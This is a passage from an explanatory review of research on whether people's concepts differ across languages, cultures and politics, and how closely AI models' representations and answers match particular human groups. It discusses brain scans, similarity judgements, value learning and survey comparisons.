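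The size of the added difficulty is uncertain, because the tests across languages and within a language used different brain locations. For the 0.65 score across languages, Vargas and Just chose the locations using scans from all 16 participants, including the people later tested, which tends to make a score too high. When they chose locations in a way closer to that of the tests within a language, the score across languages rose to 0.69.

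Scores varied widely between concepts. "Pride" scored 0.84, "force" 0.83 and "multiplication" 0.82. "Ethics" scored 0.56 and "truth" 0.55, though "ethics" had scored above 0.7 within each language. This would matter for an AI meant to share people's values, but there were so few participants that any one concept's score could easily change in a new sample.

Such differences are hard to interpret, as the example of "equality" shows. English speakers tended to think partly of social equality, while Mandarin speakers tended to think of mathematics. But the Mandarin word in the experiment, *xiangdeng*, mainly means being equal in amount, and Mandarin has another word, *pingdeng*, for equality between people. The choice of word may therefore have led the two groups to think about different concepts, so the result is not evidence that Mandarin speakers have a different idea of social equality.

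Studies of bilingual people can compare languages within the same brain. *Cortical representations are similar across English and Chinese* (Lamarre, Chen and Deniz, 2025) analysed brain scans of six people who had read the same stories in both languages. The patterns of meaning in the brain were highly similar in the two languages, for both abstract and concrete concepts. According to the Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026), bilingual people's representations are largely shared between their languages, but each language alters them in finer, systematic ways. Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages* describes recordings from single neurons in four English–Spanish bilinguals, which also point to a shared structure.

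These results show that one person need not have a separate set of concepts for each language. They are weaker evidence about people who speak only one language, because a bilingual person draws on the same life experience for both languages and has often had to treat words in one as equivalent to words in the other.

### How association cortex can be both alike and individual

In the map from Guo and colleagues, speakers of different languages look most alike in association cortex, which includes many higher-level regions. This seems to conflict with the evidence that individuals differ more in higher-level regions than in regions closer to the senses.

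This is partly because comparing across languages puts sensory regions at a disadvantage. Chinese and French sound different, so regions that follow the sounds of speech will respond differently even if they work the same way in everyone. Association cortex scores higher because it responds more to the sentences' meaning, which the translators preserved.

Averaging explains more. Suppose the variation in a region's distances has three independent parts: one that everybody shares, one that is stable in each person but unrelated between people, and noise. The correlation between two people is then the shared part divided by the total. Averaging n people in each language group leaves the shared part intact and shrinks the other two to 1/n of their size, so the correlation between the group averages is

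shared / (shared + (personal + noise)/n)

The table applies this to two regions, with invented amounts of variation and groups of 30 people.

| Region | Shared | Personal | Noise | Correlation between two people | Correlation between two group averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Association | 4 | 12 | 16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

In the association region, personal variation is twelve times as large as in the sensory region and makes up three-quarters of what is stable in each person. The association region still has the higher correlation between groups, because it also has more shared structure and averaging across people removes most of what isn't shared. A developer who saw only the 0.81 correlation might conclude that one geometry suits everybody.

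Guo and colleagues compared each listener's distances with the average of another language group and found positive correlations. But they did this for the cortex as a whole, and a positive correlation is compatible with large personal differences. They also adjusted their map for reliability, which they estimated by comparing two halves of each language group. This shows how consistent the group is, but repeated scans of the same listeners would be needed to show how consistent each person is.

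The studies also measure different things. Guo and colleagues compared distances, whereas the studies of individual differences measured how strongly regions respond or which concepts each voxel responds to. People with the same distances can still differ on these other measures. The conflict may therefore be smaller than it looks, but nobody can say how much smaller until one study measures both kinds of variation in the same people.

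### Language is not culture

Many of these studies treat a language as if it belonged to one culture. Fu and colleagues collected ratings from English speakers in the United States, Spanish speakers in Spain and Arabic speakers in Egypt. A difference between the English and Spanish ratings could come from the languages, life in the two countries or both. Spanish speakers in Mexico might have answered differently from those in Spain.

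It is also hard to say which aspect of people's surroundings matters. Fu and colleagues found that differences in climate predicted differences in meaning better than differences in culture did, whereas Thompson and colleagues had emphasised culture. In the ratings, only climate had a significant effect in the expected direction, but eight languages form only 28 pairs, and these are not independent. In embeddings from Wikipedia and general web text, again only climate had a clear effect, but both climate and culture did in embeddings that included film subtitles.

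The 13 dimensions may also bias the comparison towards climate, since many of them concern the senses. Climate and culture also overlap, because cold countries tend to have different crops, clothes and festivals from hot ones. Neither result shows that climate or culture causes the differences, and a developer couldn't use either to work out how people in two countries differ over a concept such as fairness.

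One way to separate language from surroundings is to study people who live in the same country but grew up with different languages. Fu and colleagues also analysed brain scans of 86 people recruited in the United States, who had 45 native languages between them. Differences in the climates associated with those languages predicted differences in activity in one region, the right anterior temporal lobe. With only about two people per language, a difference between individuals can be mistaken for a difference between languages, and Fu and colleagues say the result needs replication in larger groups. The participants may also have grown up in very different countries, in which case the study doesn't fully separate language from surroundings.

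In *Language and culture modulate online semantic processing*, Ellis, Kuipers and colleagues (2015) recorded electrical activity in the brains of fluent Welsh–English bilinguals as they read sentences in both languages. True statements about Wales took less effort to process in Welsh than in English, while statements with no connection to Welsh culture took similar effort in both. Since the readers knew the same facts in both conditions, the language seems to affect how readily they use cultural knowledge. But this difference in processing doesn't necessarily mean that they had two different concepts of Wales.

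The reverse design would compare people who share a language but not a culture. The English essays that Lewis and colleagues used come fairly close, but their writers differed in native language as well as culture. A better test would compare native Spanish speakers in several countries on the same concepts.

### Direct comparisons between cultures

Most direct research on culture and thought compares East Asians with North Americans. *Culture, prefrontal volume, and memory* (Barber, Valoumas and colleagues, 2024) summarises the main claims of this research, which are that East Asians attend more to the relations between an object and its surroundings, and Westerners more to the object itself. In one task, people see a line inside a square frame and redraw it in another frame. Americans were more accurate at reproducing the line's exact length, and East Asians at keeping its length in proportion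 to the frame.

This research also reports that East Asians more often group things by how they relate in use, and Westerners by category. Given a rabbit, a carrot and a mouse, East Asians would tend to pick the mouse as the odd one out and Westerners the carrot, which would directly affect an alignment target. But the two groups may still have the same concept of a rabbit. People can switch between ways of sorting when they have a reason to, as they did in Levine and Schwarzbach's experiment, so the cultures may differ only in which way comes to mind first. Asking people from both cultures to sort the same items in both ways would help test this.

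Barber and colleagues describe Western cultures as encouraging people to think of themselves as distinct from others, and East Asian cultures as encouraging them to think of themselves in relation to others. If so, the concepts of oneself and one's mother might lie closer together in an East Asian person's geometry than in a Western person's. The brain evidence that Barber and colleagues review doesn't test this prediction, because it mostly relates people's scores on questionnaires about the self to the size of brain regions, and size doesn't show how close two concepts lie.

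The experiment by Barber and colleagues shows how uncertain such brain differences can be. They compared 58 Americans with 57 Taiwanese, aged 18 to 30, on brain structure and memory for a list of words. The Americans remembered more words after the first hearing, but the groups did about equally well after a long delay. In both groups, people with a larger rostral anterior cingulate, a region near the front of the brain, remembered less, although the researchers had predicted that larger frontal regions would go with better memory. The researchers found only a trend towards a cultural difference in how brain size relates to memory.

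The differences in brain size also only partly matched earlier findings. Previous studies mostly found larger frontal and parietal regions in Westerners and larger temporal and occipital regions in East Asians. Barber and colleagues found one frontal region larger in the Americans and another larger in the Taiwanese, while part of occipital cortex was larger in the Americans. These mixed results don't refute the claims about attention and the self, which rest on separate behavioural studies. But the brain results are a poor basis for deciding how an AI's concepts should differ between American and Taiwanese users.

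### Whom the samples leave out

Psychologists most often study people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. University researchers tend to recruit people who live nearby and then describe the results as facts about people in general. Comparing Americans with East Asians only partly corrects this. Barber and colleagues recruited around Brandeis University and National Taiwan University, so only one of their groups was Western, but both came from educated, industrialised, rich and democratic places. Farmers in rural Taiwan might differ from both groups.

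Studies of text also miss some languages and speakers. Thompson and colleagues could include only languages with a large enough Wikipedia, which is written by people with the education and time to do so. The widest sample comes from Fu and colleagues, who used dictionary data on 2,681 languages, 1,813 of them from outside Europe and Asia. They looked at which pairs of meanings tend to share a word, as when one word covers both "hand" and "arm". Meanings close together on their 13 dimensions were more likely to share a word, including in the languages from outside Europe and Asia. This is good evidence that some broad relations between concepts are widespread, but a study of what languages have in common would not reveal how a particular group of speakers differs.

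A pattern can look universal in a narrow sample just because the people sampled had a similar education. Number words align so well partly because most of the languages that Thompson and colleagues studied have the same counting system. Some languages have only a few number words, and their speakers might not fit the pattern at all.

Recruiting more people from the same places doesn't make a sample more representative. Suppose two populations are equally large, and 80 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second hold a certain version of a concept. Half of all people then hold it. If 90 per cent of the participants come from the first population, the estimate will be 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20, or 74 per cent. A sample ten times as large, drawn in the same proportions, would still give 74 per cent.

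## Must an AI share people's concepts to share their values?

Differences between people's concepts matter for alignment only if an AI needs human concepts. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI systems have to agree on concepts before they can agree on values. It rejects the possibility that a system might organise the world in its own way and still do what people want.

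### From values to concepts

People express values in terms of concepts. A rule such as "don't endanger pedestrians" protects only what its follower counts as a pedestrian, and the words alone don't determine what that is. Rane and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and everything the linguist observes would fit either meaning.

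People who share a language can usually ignore the possibility that they attach different concepts to the same word, because they have similar bodies and experiences. An AI system has much less in common with them, so its fluent use of a word is weaker evidence that it has the usual concept. It could therefore accept a value in the same words people use but apply it to the wrong things.

Rane and colleagues discuss a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian who was not using a crosswalk. They say the system had no concept of someone crossing a street anywhere else. Such a car could obey the rule "avoid pedestrians" under its own concept of a pedestrian and still hit people. Training it to give pedestrians more importance wouldn't help, because it would not classify the person in the road as a pedestrian.

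This case supports only a modest conclusion, because engineers could correct the fault by teaching the system that pedestrians cross anywhere, without making the rest of its representations human-like. Rane and colleagues set the practical goal that talking to an AI should work as well as talking to a person. They also note that a model whose geometry resembles a human one may still not use concepts as people do. Their argument therefore supports concept alignment more strongly than representational alignment. Experiments are needed to determine whether a human-like geometry helps a system learn people's values.

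### Learning values from a table of similarities

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) ran such an experiment in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. People rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, fairness, honesty and loyalty. Each scale had 20 raters, and the researchers averaged their ratings.

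A simple learning program then had to discover these ratings by trial and error. At each of 1,000 steps it received a list of ten actions, chose one, and got a reward close to that action's average rating. In this phase it could try only 25 of the 50 actions. The researchers then stopped the learning and tested the program on the other 25.

The program's only information about the actions was a fixed table of how similar each pair was, which it used to predict the ratings of actions it hadn't tried. In simplified form, each prediction is an average of the ratings it has already seen, weighted by similarity. Suppose stealing the quarter scored 5 and paying for coffee scored 80, and the program has to predict the score for refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride. Most people would probably find this more like the theft. With weights of 0.8 for the theft and 0.2 for the coffee, the prediction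 is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 80 = 20. A table that grouped actions by topic might rate refusing to pay the driver as more like paying for coffee, since both concern payment. With the weights reversed, the prediction would be 65, and the program would treat refusing to pay as fairly good.

Wynn and colleagues took their tables from 20 language models, all now old. They measured how human-like each table was by correlating it with the average similarity ratings of a separate group of 200 people. The correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, with GPT-4 the highest, so no table was very close to the human one.

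They then correlated these scores with the program's results. The table below gives five of the ten values. A "bad" action is one that people rated below 50.

| Value | Reward while learning | Bad actions while learning | Reward on new actions | Bad actions among new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
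| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

More human-like tables were associated with better results on new actions for nine of the ten values. The exception was the difficulty of an action, which Wynn and colleagues suspect depends too much on each person's abilities for a shared human representation to help.

The results for safety during learning are less clear. For four values, including morality and loyalty, programs with more human-like tables tended to choose slightly more bad actions. Wynn and colleagues explain that these programs chose more actions rated just under 50 but far fewer rated near 0. This fits with their higher rewards, but it means that whether they were safer depends on how one counts harm.

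### What the correlations establish

Correlations across 20 models can't show that human-likeness caused the better results, because the more human-like tables may also have been more informative in other ways. The reported significance levels also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Most of the correlations, including some as small as 0.13, have p-values below 0.0001. A correlation that small can't have a p-value that low with only 20 models, so the calculation presumably counted each model's 100 repeated runs as separate evidence. Repeated runs give a more precise measure of each table's performance, but they don't add more tables.

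Wynn and colleagues also ran a more convincing test. They moved each model's table gradually towards the human one without changing anything else, and the program improved on every measure. So in this task, a human table does help a learner that has no other information. They also compared the human table with one based only on the number of characters in each description. When learning morality, the program took about 38 bad actions in 1,000 steps with the human table and 594 with the other. But the length of a description has almost nothing to do with morality, so nearly any sensible table would have done better than the one based on length.

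None of this shows that a human-like table is necessary. A learner would probably pick up fairness faster from a table that placed actions close together when their fairness ratings were similar than from one based on people's general sense of similarity. In simulations, Wynn and colleagues treated a table of this kind, built from the scores to be learned, as the perfectly aligned case. Correlations between alignment and reward reached 0.75 in those simulations, but they mostly reflect how much of the answer the table already contained. The human table may also contain part of the answer, since people may find stealing and refusing to pay a fare similar partly because both are wrong.

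Both kinds of rating came from English-speaking internet users in the United States. "Human-like" therefore means close to the average of one group of these users, and the program learned the average values of others from the same population. The experiment doesn't show whether that table would help the program learn the values of someone who groups actions differently. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing individual and cultural differences.

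### One word, two concepts

People can share a concept and still disagree about values, or appear to agree while holding different concepts. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes divergence, the distance between two people's judgements, from misalignment, a mismatch in how they represent the matter.

Suppose Ana and Ben have to divide a £900 bonus. Ana says a fair division gives her £600, and Ben says it gives them £450 each. They may both think fair shares are proportional to hours worked, but Ana believes she worked 20 hours and Ben worked 10, while Ben believes they each worked 15. In that case they share a concept of fairness and disagree about a fact, which a time sheet would settle. Or they may agree that Ana worked 20 hours and Ben worked 10, but Ben uses "fair" to mean equal, so a time sheet wouldn't settle their disagreement. They propose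 the same amounts in both cases, so the amounts alone don't show whether they disagree about the hours or mean different things by "fair".

The same goes for "harm". Two people may both count a hurtful joke as harm and disagree about how much it hurt, or one of them may not count hurt feelings as harm at all.

The line is not always sharp, because one could also say that Ana and Ben share the concept of fairness but have rival theories of what it requires. An AI that has to divide the money fairly would face the same choice under either description. A shared concept also would not guarantee shared values. Ben could accept that £600 for Ana is the fair division and still prefer equal shares because he cares more about avoiding resentment.

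People can also reach the same answer using different concepts. If Ana and Ben had each worked 15 hours, each would get £450 under both concepts of fairness, and neither would notice that the other meant something different by the word. Oktar and colleagues give a historical example. Galileo placed the sun at the centre of the universe and Pope Urban VIII placed the earth there, but early models of both kinds made very similar predictions about where the planets would appear in the sky, so someone who compared only those predictions would have concluded that the two men agreed.

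The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More evidence often helps people who share a representation agree, but it can drive others further apart. In another of Oktar and colleagues' examples, two people hear the same source argue that humans are changing the climate. One believes the source usually tells the truth and the other believes it usually doesn't, so each new statement moves them in opposite directions. Likewise, if an AI's concept of fairness ignores hours worked, giving it more accurate time sheets would not correct that concept.

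### What brain scans of political division detect

People with different politics may use the same words for different concepts. *Conservative and liberal attitudes drive polarized neural responses to political content* (Leong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports brain scans of 38 people in the United States as they watched 24 short videos about immigration. The researchers split them into a more conservative and a more liberal half, then measured how closely each person's brain activity rose and fell with their own group's average and with the other group's.

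People's brain activity followed their own group's more closely than the other group's in only one region, the left dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which earlier studies had linked to how people interpret stories. The groups did not differ significantly in the primary visual and auditory areas, so Leong and colleagues conclude that both groups took in the same sights and sounds but interpreted them differently. The gap in activity between the groups widened when speakers used words about risk, by 0.037 standard deviations for each additional percentage point of such words. But an exploratory analysis of pairs of people found no region where those with closer attitudes had significantly more similar responses.

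People who share a concept can still interpret things differently. For example, two people can have the same concept of a border wall but respond differently to a speech about one because they want different things. *Threat and blame frames in political rhetoric about societal issues* found that brain activity was less alike across viewers when video clips were presented in terms of threat or blame than when they were presented neutrally. This suggests that such responses change easily, and the change of framing is unlikely to have given anyone new concepts within minutes.

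*Polarized neural responses to political narratives are sensitive to small variations* (Zebarjadi, Kluge and colleagues, 2025) found differences in brain responses even between people with similar opinions. The researchers scanned 40 people in Finland who listened to statements for and against immigration. Most supported it, with a median score of 2.7 on a scale from −4 to 4. In several brain regions, responses were more strongly correlated within the more and less supportive halves than between them, by 0.07 to 0.11. These figures are probably too high, because they come from the places where the difference was clearest. After correction for the number of tests, the size of the effect in individual people was not significantly related to the attitudes they reported. People this close in opinion seem unlikely to have had different concepts of immigration.

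Similar brain activity doesn't show that people share a view. Brown University's *Despite vast ideological differences, political extremists exhibit similar brain processing* (2025) describes an experiment in which 44 people, half from each side of politics, watched a video in a scanner. Oriel FeldmanHall, one of the researchers, says in Scimex's *Political polar opposites process information in similar ways* that the brains of extreme liberals and extreme conservatives appeared to process the content very similarly, while moderates varied much more. Similarity in brain activity may therefore partly reflect how strongly people react to politics.

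*Shared neural representations and temporal segmentation of political content predict ideological similarity* (de Bruin, van Baar and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing concepts. The researchers analysed data from 21 conservatives and 22 liberals, who read single words such as "abortion" and "immigration" in a brain scanner. Afterwards they arranged 30 political words on a screen, placing words they considered similar in meaning close together. The researchers could then compare the geometries of every pair of people.

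Pairs with closer political views arranged the words more alike, with a standardised coefficient of 0.094. In the brain, political views were linked to geometries in the striatum, which responds to how valuable things are, and in the temporoparietal junction, which is involved in thinking about other minds. Those coefficients were between 0.071 and 0.130. Squaring a standardised coefficient roughly estimates the share of variation it accounts for, which is less than 2 per cent in all these cases. Political views therefore predict very little about how similarly two people organise these words.

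Even these differences may be in people's attitudes rather than their concepts. Someone who opposes abortion may place "abortion" near "murder" because they condemn it, though they would agree with a supporter about which procedures count as abortions. The striatum's role in valuing things fits this explanation. Differences in attitude could also explain Marti and colleagues' finding that people's concepts vary more for politicians than for animals. A better test would ask people whether a word applies to new cases. If a person's geometry predicted their answers after researchers controlled for their attitudes, that would be good evidence of a difference in concepts.

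Research on moral judgement leaves the same question open. UC Santa Barbara's *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns in the brain* describes a study in which 64 people judged short accounts of wrongdoing, such as cheating or disloyalty, and breaches of convention, such as drinking coffee with a spoon. All the moral cases engaged a common network of brain regions, but a program could identify the kind of wrong a person was judging from finer patterns of activity. This shows that people's brains distinguish unfairness from disloyalty, but not that people differ in what they count as unfair. The study also found differences between liberals and conservatives, though the announcement doesn't give their size. René Weber, who led the team, takes them to mean that the two sides probably emphasise different values, which they could do even if they shared the same concepts.

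### Coordinating without matching concepts

People often cooperate well even though their concepts differ, which is a serious problem for the claim that an AI must share human concepts. For example, people can lay a table together even if they disagree about what counts as a mug, a cup or a bowl. *Avoiding Conflict* (Kabbach and Herbelot, 2021) cites experiments in which people disagreed in this way, and in which their ratings of word similarity agreed only moderately (0.44 to 0.63).

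Kabbach and Herbelot argue that communication requires compatible concepts, not identical ones. They used word models trained on different collections of text to stand in for speakers with different experiences. They could make the overall structures of two models more similar by choosing which dimensions of each to keep. This often worked even when the chosen dimensions did not correlate with one another. They conclude that communication depends more on avoiding conflict than on maximising agreement. Their experiments with models show that differently built systems can be compatible, but not that human conversation works this way.

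Applied to AI, the objection is that a system could keep its own concepts and learn to translate, by predicting how a particular person uses "fair". Wynn and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They also had nine chat models play their game directly in words, and the models made almost no bad choices. The worst averaged about three per run, and most averaged fewer than one. Yet the similarity ratings from one of the nine, GPT-4, correlated with people's at only 0.40. A system that translates could also serve both Ana and Ben, while a single built-in concept of fairness would suit at most one of them.

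In principle, the objection is right. If a system could predict Ana's use of "fair" in every possible case, it would not matter to her how the system organised the concept internally.

### Cases that nobody has checked

Nobody can test every case, and different concepts can agree on all the cases tested. Suppose an AI learns about fair pay only from teams whose members all worked the same hours. An AI that had learned "equal shares" would score as well as one that had learned "in proportion to hours". The difference would show only when someone worked longer than the others. Training on human ratings doesn't remove this problem. Rane and colleagues point out that such training shapes behaviour, and that it is unclear whether it leads an AI to form human-like concepts.

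People face the same difficulty, but they can correct each other. Someone who imagines a red apple can easily adjust when a friend says the apple is green. This works only if one of them notices the misunderstanding in time, and people discovered the problem with the Uber car's concept of a pedestrian only after the car had killed someone.

A less dramatic example comes from 1990s computer interfaces that people controlled by typing verbs. Kabbach and Herbelot report that agreement on which word to use for a given function was only 0.07 to 0.18, which caused practical problems for the designers. Colleagues with the same disagreement might have needed only a quick question to resolve it.

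An AI therefore needs to extend a concept to new cases as the people concerned would, or recognise when it can't. A human-like geometry may help, since human-like tables were most useful for untried actions in the experiments by Wynn and colleagues. Alternatively, the system could consider several possible concepts and ask when they lead to different answers. It could divide the money without asking if Ana and Ben had worked equal hours, and ask what they meant by "fair" if they hadn't. But this works only if the right concept is among those it considers. The Uber car would not have asked if none of its concepts of a pedestrian included someone crossing away from a crosswalk.

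People's own concepts may also diverge in unfamiliar cases. Ana and Ben agree about what is fair when they have worked equal hours but disagree when Ana has worked 20 hours and Ben 10, so an AI with a human concept of fairness would still need to have a particular person's concept. Averaging their answers would give Ana £525, which neither of them considers fair.

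## Whose concepts do present AI systems match?

When researchers report that an AI model agrees with "humans", they have compared it with particular people. Comparisons with brain activity usually use a handful of volunteers, and comparisons with similarity judgements mostly use people who do small paid tasks online. Both kinds of comparison can examine a model's internal representations. Most research on AI and culture instead examines a model's answers, which are less direct evidence of how it organises concepts.

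### The people behind the benchmarks

Much of the research comparing vision models with brains uses the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains brain scans of eight people who each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. All eight were right-handed and aged 19 to 32, and six were women, according to *Unveiling the functional specialisation of human white matter circuits with naturalistic stimuli*. *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps* notes that the University of Minnesota's review board approved the project, so the participants presumably lived near the university's scanners. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* uses data from only the four who completed every session.

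Some general claims rest on data from these eight people. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, report that these representations align with those of language models. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that image networks of very different designs learn a shared set of dimensions, and that these dimensions match the brain best. They call these dimensions universal because many networks share them, which doesn't show that many people do. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions hardly changed its similarity to the brain. A similarity score that depends so little on detail would probably miss the finer differences that Han and Bonner found between film viewers.

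A lot of data from each of eight people is enough to test whether a model can predict brain activity, but eight people are too few to show how brains vary. If one person in ten organised a concept differently, a random group of eight would include no such person 43 per cent of the time.

Even among these eight, agreement with AI varies. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, the same model predicted brain activity better for participants 5 and 6 than for participants 7 and 8. This doesn't show that its concepts are closer to those of participants 5 and 6, because the score is the share of variation in brain responses that the model predicts, and noisy recordings lower it. A model that captures 60 per cent of the predictable variation scores 0.30 for someone whose noise ceiling is 0.5, but 0.18 for someone whose ceiling is 0.3.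 The researchers also fitted a separate regression to every voxel in every person, which can give more weight to whichever of the model's features suit that person, so the score is a poor guide to whose concepts the model shares.

In all eight people, models that recognised images better also better predicted activity in a brain region that responds to bodies. But even in the best-matched regions, the typical model reached only about 60 per cent of the noise ceiling, which is estimated by showing a person the same picture several times. The other 40 per cent is therefore activity that is consistent within each person but that the model fails to predict. Some of it may be unique to that person, and some may be common to everyone but missing from the models.

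Similarity judgements come from many more people. The odd-one-out data from Hebart and colleagues cover 12,340 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* gives their average age as 37, with a standard deviation of 12, so probably few were over 65, though more than 5,000 gave no age. Workers gave about 380 answers each on average, far too few to reconstruct one person's geometry of 1,854 objects, so a model trained on these data can learn only a pooled geometry.

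### Training a vision model on human judgements

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, used an earlier set of these judgements, from 5,301 workers, to test whether image networks choose the same odd one out as people. From each set of three pictures, they paired the two that a network represents most similarly and counted the third as its odd one out. Making networks larger or changing their architecture had almost no effect on agreement with people, while the training data and the training objective mattered much more. Accuracy at recognising images was almost unrelated to agreement (correlation 0.099).

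The researchers could increase agreement by applying a linear transformation to a network's representations. Suppose a network describes each animal by two numbers, one for being a bird and one for living in water. The robin is (1, 0), the penguin (1, 1) and the salmon (0, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives a similarity of 1 for robin and penguin, 1 for penguin and salmon, and 0 for robin and salmon. The probability that a pair counts as the most similar is

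p(pair) = e^(similarity of the pair) / (sum of e^(similarity) over all three pairs)

The robin and the salmon therefore each have a 42 per cent chance of being the odd one out. If people choose the salmon, training can double the first number, which makes the robin (2, 0) and the penguin (2, 1). The similarity of robin and penguin rises to 4 and the other two similarities stay the same, so the salmon now has a 94 per cent chance of being the odd one out. The transformation applies to every picture, including those nobody has judged. Transformations learned from the workers' choices also improved agreement with two other groups of 20 people, who had arranged different pictures on a screen.

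In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) describe AligNet, a newer method that changes the networks themselves. They fitted a statistical model to the full set of 4.70 million judgements to estimate how probable each choice is for any three objects. They then transformed the representations of SigLIP, a model that relates pictures to text, to reproduce these probabilities. This raised SigLIP's agreement with the workers from 44.2 to 61.7 per cent, against a noise ceiling of 66.7 per cent.

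The researchers then used the adjusted SigLIP to sort more than a million pictures into 500 clusters and to generate probabilities for ten million new triplets. With SigLIP as the teacher, they trained other networks to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original settings. What those networks learned about human similarity judgments was therefore mostly SigLIP's extrapolation from the workers' answers.

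To test the result, the team recruited 508 people through Prolific, another site for paid online studies, and kept data from 473 after exclusions. Participants had to be fluent in English and aged 18 to 50, so the test left out older people. Five people judged each triplet, and a network scored a point when it matched the majority. The table gives the percentage of matches across the networks.

| Pictures in the triplet | Before training | After training | One person against the others |
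|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36–57 | 66–69 | 62 |
| All from one category | 46–63 | 59–63 | 66 |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94 | up to 93 | 89 |

The trained networks outscored people on triplets from three different categories because the test measures agreement with the majority. If four out of five people choose the salmon, a network that also chooses it scores 100 per cent, while the people average 80 per cent. A network can beat the human figure by learning the most common answer to each question, even if no single person gives the most common answer every time.

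Developers also have a practical reason to use such training. When networks had to classify pictures after seeing one labelled example per category, AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 cases.

This training preserves differences between people only as uncertainty. Suppose half the workers sort animals by kind and choose the salmon, and half sort them by habitat and choose the robin. The best-fitting network gives each choice a probability of about a half, as it would if every worker were undecided. A worker who goes by habitat for penguins will probably do the same for seals, but the network doesn't capture this link because it treats each triplet separately.

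The networks did learn which questions people find hard. On triplets from three different categories, their uncertainty correlated at about 0.5 with how long people took to answer. For some networks, this correlation was close to zero before training. But people can answer quickly and still disagree, so this is weak evidence that the networks represent disagreement.

Training on pooled judgements may still bring a network closer to everyone in such a sample. When an AligNet model and a comparison model that relied more on superficial style gave different answers, every participant agreed with AligNet more often. This suggests that the participants share a broad organisation of concepts that the comparison model lacked. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that representations may vary systematically between individuals and cultures, which their method doesn't address.

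### Simulated populations

A language model learns from text by many different people and can answer in different voices, so it might preserve more of their variety. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested this by simulating populations with ten small open models. They simulated different people either by raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, or by beginning each prompt with a persona that specified race, gender, hometown, age and occupation. For comparison, they also began prompts with unrelated text or scrambled words.

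In one task, 150 simulated people each named a colour for 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation", and then did so again. One person's two answers for a word will be closer together than two people's answers if people have their own associations, but about as far apart if everyone has the same ones. The researchers subtracted the first distance from the second and divided the result by √2. Someone whose own answers are 10 units apart, but who is 30 units from other people on average, scores 20/√2, or about 14. Real people averaged 15.8, and none of the simulated populations scored that high.

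In the other task, 1,800 simulated people answered the questions about animals and politicians that Marti and colleagues had used. Murthy and colleagues put the probability that real people have more than one concept of a word at 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Marti and colleagues had put this probability close to 1 for every word, so the lower figures presumably measure something else, perhaps the chance that two random people differ. Most simulated populations scored far lower than real people. Murthy and colleagues state in their summary that no model reached human diversity, but a few models without preference training did so in this task. The models also generally failed to reproduce people's greater disagreement about politicians than about animals.

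Preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people or another AI prefer, reduced diversity further in most cases. The main exceptions were models from the Gemma family. On average, it lowered the colour score by about 0.5 and the probability of more than one concept by about 0.08. These reductions are small compared with the human figures, so most of the shortfall seems to have another cause.

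The evidence is also mostly about training on an AI's preferences. Only one of the five pairs of models included a model trained on human preferences, and Murthy and colleagues had to drop the model without that training from the pair because it gave too many invalid answers. All the models had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so larger ones may behave differently.

Unrelated and scrambled text increased diversity more than personas did. Developers therefore can't assume that asking a model to play people of different ages and occupations will reproduce how those people's concepts differ. These differences may depend on experiences that a short demographic description leaves out.

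### Which countries' answers do models give?

In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues reported in *Which Humans?* that language models' answers to psychological questionnaires most resembled those of WEIRD populations. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, list it among several early studies that found this leaning. Comparisons with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics and morality, gave similar results. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models' answers matched those of only a few countries well. It also found that asking in a different language moved answers towards those of particular countries, although other studies that Daryani and colleagues cite found no consistent improvement.

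Newer models do much better when the prompt names a country. Daryani and colleagues took ten measures from the survey for 40 countries and tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash on them. They asked each model what share of a country's adults would choose each answer, repeated every question ten times and averaged the results. They then placed the models' answers and the real ones on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to concern with tolerance and self-expression.

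The models generally placed countries close to their most recent surveyed positions, but these placements were several years out of date. The models also understated how much countries had changed, showed change where there had been little, and rarely reproduced reversals in direction. A developer who relied on them for a country's current values could therefore miss a recent change.

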